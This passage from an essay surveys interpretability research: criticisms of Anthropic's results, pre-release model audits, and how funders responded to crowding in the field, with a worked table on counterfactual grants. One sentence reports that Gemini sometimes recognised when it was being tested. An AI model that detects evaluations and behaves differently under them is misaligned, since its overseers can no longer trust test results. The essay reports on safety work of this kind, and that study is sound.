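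*Anthropic's global workvibes theory* relayed criticisms by Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer. He pointed out that the logit lens, an older and simpler technique that shows which words each layer's activations come closest to, captures much of the same structure. He also reported that some openly available models lacked the clear division into stages that Anthropic had described. These points make the findings look less new and less general, but they don't explain away the experiments in which changing one pattern changed the model's answers.

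By then, some companies regularly used interpretability to check models before release. Anthropic used it in audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro drew on work by Nanda's team, which used language models to search records of Gemini's training and found signs that Gemini sometimes recognised tests. The team didn't need to examine activations. This work counts as interpretability under the team's new definition, but not under one limited to circuits.

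The field's reputation recovered less evenly than its output. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised. He described an incredible pace of innovation and a fast-growing number of successes, but also responses that ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Potts and Nanda both work in the field, so their optimism is weaker evidence of a revival than OpenAI's decision to bring in Goodfire after its own security failures in 2026. OpenAI had a practical problem to solve and could have spent the money on something else.

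### What funders and programmes changed

The clearest case of crowding changing anyone's plans is MATS, which judged interpretability overrepresented among its scholars and planned a smaller share for it in summer 2024. It made that judgement well before Google DeepMind published its results on sparse autoencoders.

The Long-Term Future Fund also became somewhat more selective about mechanistic interpretability, mainly because other funders had arrived. This is also a form of crowding, but of funding rather than researchers. A fund can reasonably do this without losing confidence in the research. Suppose an interpretability project would do 30 units of good, and there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else will pay for it if the fund doesn't. The fund's grant then adds only 12 units on average. A grant to a project worth 20 units, with a 10 per cent chance of other funding, would add 18,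 so the fund should choose that project even though it thinks the first is better.

| Project | Good it would do | Chance that someone else pays | What the fund's grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Other safety research | 20 | 10% | 18 |

This reasoning depends on whether the other funders would support the same project. Raising the threshold slightly for the whole field is therefore a blunt response to their arrival, because it also applies to projects they would not support.

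Open Philanthropy kept interpretability in its 2025 request for research proposals. The 21 areas included monitoring models through their activations, practical uses of methods that look inside a model, and toy models for interpretability. This left room for both pragmatic and more basic research. The funder set a high bar for some areas, which could be a response to crowding, to doubts that a subject will produce results, or to the difficulty of recognising good projects.

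The request also came out in February 2025, so it can't have been a response to the change of mind about sparse autoencoders that Nanda's team announced that March, or to the team's broader turn to pragmatic work that December.
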